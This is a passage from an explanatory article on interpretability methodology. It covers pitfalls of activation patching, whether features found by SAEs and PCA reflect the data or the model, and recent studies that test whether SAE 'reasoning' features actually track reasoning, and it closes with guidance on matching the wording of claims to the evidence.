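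Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on directions from DAS, the supervised method in the *MIB* comparison. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a learned direction in the last layer changed the model's judgement of film reviews about three times as much as patching the whole activation. At one word in another sentence, patching the whole activation had almost no effect, but patching a learned direction had about half the effect of changing the entire input. The usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects. When they instead trained the last-layer directions to match the effect of changing the entire input, most of the excess disappeared in tests on 14 models.

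The comparison tests whether an effect is too large, but not whether the direction is right. In the tiny network, the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as the whole patch. Conversely, Makelov and colleagues validated a residual-stream direction in GPT-2 with further experiments, although its effect was somewhat larger than that of the whole activation. PCA and SAEs don't train directions to maximise an effect, but trying thousands of features and reporting the one with the largest effect could introduce a similar bias.

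### Structure in the data or in the model?

More generally, critics of methods that look only at activations argue that the patterns these methods find may reflect the data more than the model's computation. Suppose a model receives pairs of numbers that always lie on a complicated curve, but processes the two numbers independently. The curve will appear in the model's activations, and an SAE may learn features for different sections of it, even though the model doesn't use the relationship between the numbers.

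The computation itself can also produce misleading patterns. Suppose ten neurons together calculate the square of a number, and the next layer uses only one weighted sum of them. Their activations vary in other directions too, as a by-product of the calculation. The activations alone don't identify the direction that the next layer uses, so PCA won't necessarily find it.

Sparsity also doesn't show which units the model uses. As with background and task in the toy data, an SAE can learn a feature for each combination of colour and shape, such as "red square", even if the model handles the two separately.

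Heap and colleagues' results for random networks support the concern, though it may be more serious for language than for other data. They cite a 2024 study in which Karvonen and colleagues used SAEs and found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones.

Interventions can help show whether a model uses a pattern, because changing a pattern the model doesn't use should have no effect. But they don't always identify the units the model itself uses. Editing a "red square" feature could have the predicted effect even if the model handles colour and shape separately.

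The exact units may not matter to someone who only wants to know which topics are present, as long as people can understand the description, but they matter a great deal when the goal is to change the colour without changing the shape. Containing the right information isn't enough to make a decomposition useful, because the raw coordinates also contain all the information in an activation.

Researchers can also include later layers in the decomposition. In the squaring example, the output's gradient, which measures its sensitivity to each neuron, always points along the weighted sum that the next layer uses, so PCA on the gradients would find the right direction. Other methods train a dictionary to preserve the model's output, or to predict a layer's output from its input. These methods can still pick up unused structure, since a layer that only rotates the curve will pass it on intact. Activation-only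 methods can still be useful despite the criticism, but their components are candidates until evidence from later layers supports them.

### A component called "reasoning"

Suppose researchers name a component "reasoning" because it is more active on worked solutions than on direct answers, but it actually tracks only position, with an activity of t/100 at token t. Its average activity is about 1.0 over a 200-token solution and 0.1 over a 20-token answer. This roughly tenfold difference comes from length rather than reasoning, and it disappears when researchers compare only the first 20 tokens of each text.

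| What the component might track | Control | Result that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer format | Write numbered steps that solve nothing, and real solutions in plain prose | It is active on the empty steps, or inactive on the prose |
| Typical words and symbols | Insert them into unrelated text | Its activity rises |
| Prompt length | Add irrelevant text to the short prompts until the lengths match | The difference disappears |
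| Token position | Put the same solution earlier or later in a text | Its activity changes with the position |

Several published "reasoning" features may be responding to mathematical text rather than to reasoning. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) reports that feature activations were concentrated on formal notation and LaTeX, the code for typesetting formulas. In *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026), the words most associated with reasoning features at layer 20 were mainly names of mathematical topics and objects.

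Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this more systematically. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 SAE features that best distinguished reasoning text from ordinary web text. They inserted a few of each feature's most activating words or phrases into ordinary text. Depending on the combination, 45–90% of the features became more active, counting increases as small as 0.2 standard deviations and using whichever insertion method worked best for each feature. With a threshold of 0.8 standard deviations, the range in the main results was 23–66%.

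A language model then tried to find counterexamples for 248 of the remaining features. It wrote texts that contained no reasoning but made a feature strongly active, and it paraphrased real reasoning so that the feature became almost inactive. None of the features passed this test. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". The test was strict, however, because the language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples. The main text doesn't report how often features with uncontroversial names would fail it.

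Ma and colleagues argue that sparsity favours such phrases. Suppose a reasoning activation has a cue of size 5 along one direction, plus random variation along 100 others, each with standard deviation 1. The variation has four times the squared length of the cue. An L1 penalty that shrinks each amount by 2 leaves 36% of the cue's squared length but only about 1% of the variation's. A recurring word can therefore survive while the more varied parts of reasoning mostly disappear. This calculation assumes a fixed dictionary, so it offers a possible explanation but doesn't show that training works this way.

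He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, present the best opposing evidence. They strengthened a single SAE feature as Llama-3.1-8B began its answer, using a prompt that didn't ask for reasoning. Accuracy on GSM8K maths problems rose from 24.5% to 73.3%, compared with 79.3% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The feature also passed a format control. When the prompt asked for a restatement of the problem with "First" and "Next" but no calculations, the feature was even less active than when the prompt asked for a direct answer.

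The average answer also grew from 17 to 83 tokens, so the feature may trigger the model to write out its working. He et al. likewise describe it as a "reasoning-mode signal" rather than a measure of correctness. In Qwen3-4B, suppressing 25 such features reduced accuracy from 61.1% to 12.1% even though the answers stayed long. This suggests that the features do more than lengthen answers, but the main text includes no comparison with suppressing 25 other features, so general damage to the model could also explain the drop.

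The two sets of results are compatible. Ma and colleagues tested whether features detect reasoning in text the model reads, whereas He and colleagues looked for features that make the model start reasoning. Ma and colleagues also steered with three features, which left accuracy unchanged or reduced it, but they had chosen those features for their activity, not their effect on answers.

Passing one control doesn't mean a component will pass the others. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) trained classifiers to recognise which step of a solution an activation came from, using answers with labels such as "Step 2:". The classifiers still worked well on answers without those labels, with best-layer accuracies above 84%, so the labels can't explain the result. But later steps also come later in the answer, so one would have to vary the length of each step to rule out token position.

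### Wording that fits the evidence

| Evidence | Wording | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Activity differs between two sets of texts | "varies with" | The texts may also differ in length, position, format or topic |
| The name predicts activity on new texts, including near misses and paraphrases | "responds to" | The model may not use the component |
| Adding the component changes the output as predicted, and more than control edits of the same size do | "can cause" | The model may not normally produce the behaviour this way |
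| Swapping in values from other prompts changes the output as predicted, without exceeding the effect of the whole activation | "can carry information that affects" | The swap may work through a dormant pathway |
| The swaps work on new prompts, replacing the value with its mean impairs the named behaviour but not others, and experiments on later layers confirm the pathway | "is used for", in that model and on those kinds of prompts | Other components may do the same job |

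Some researchers say a model "represents" any information they can read from its activations, while others reserve the word for information the model uses. By the standards in the table, many of Ma and colleagues' features respond to phrases common in worked solutions, and He and colleagues' Llama feature can make the model work through a problem before answering. Calling any of these features "the reasoning feature" would claim more than the experiments show.
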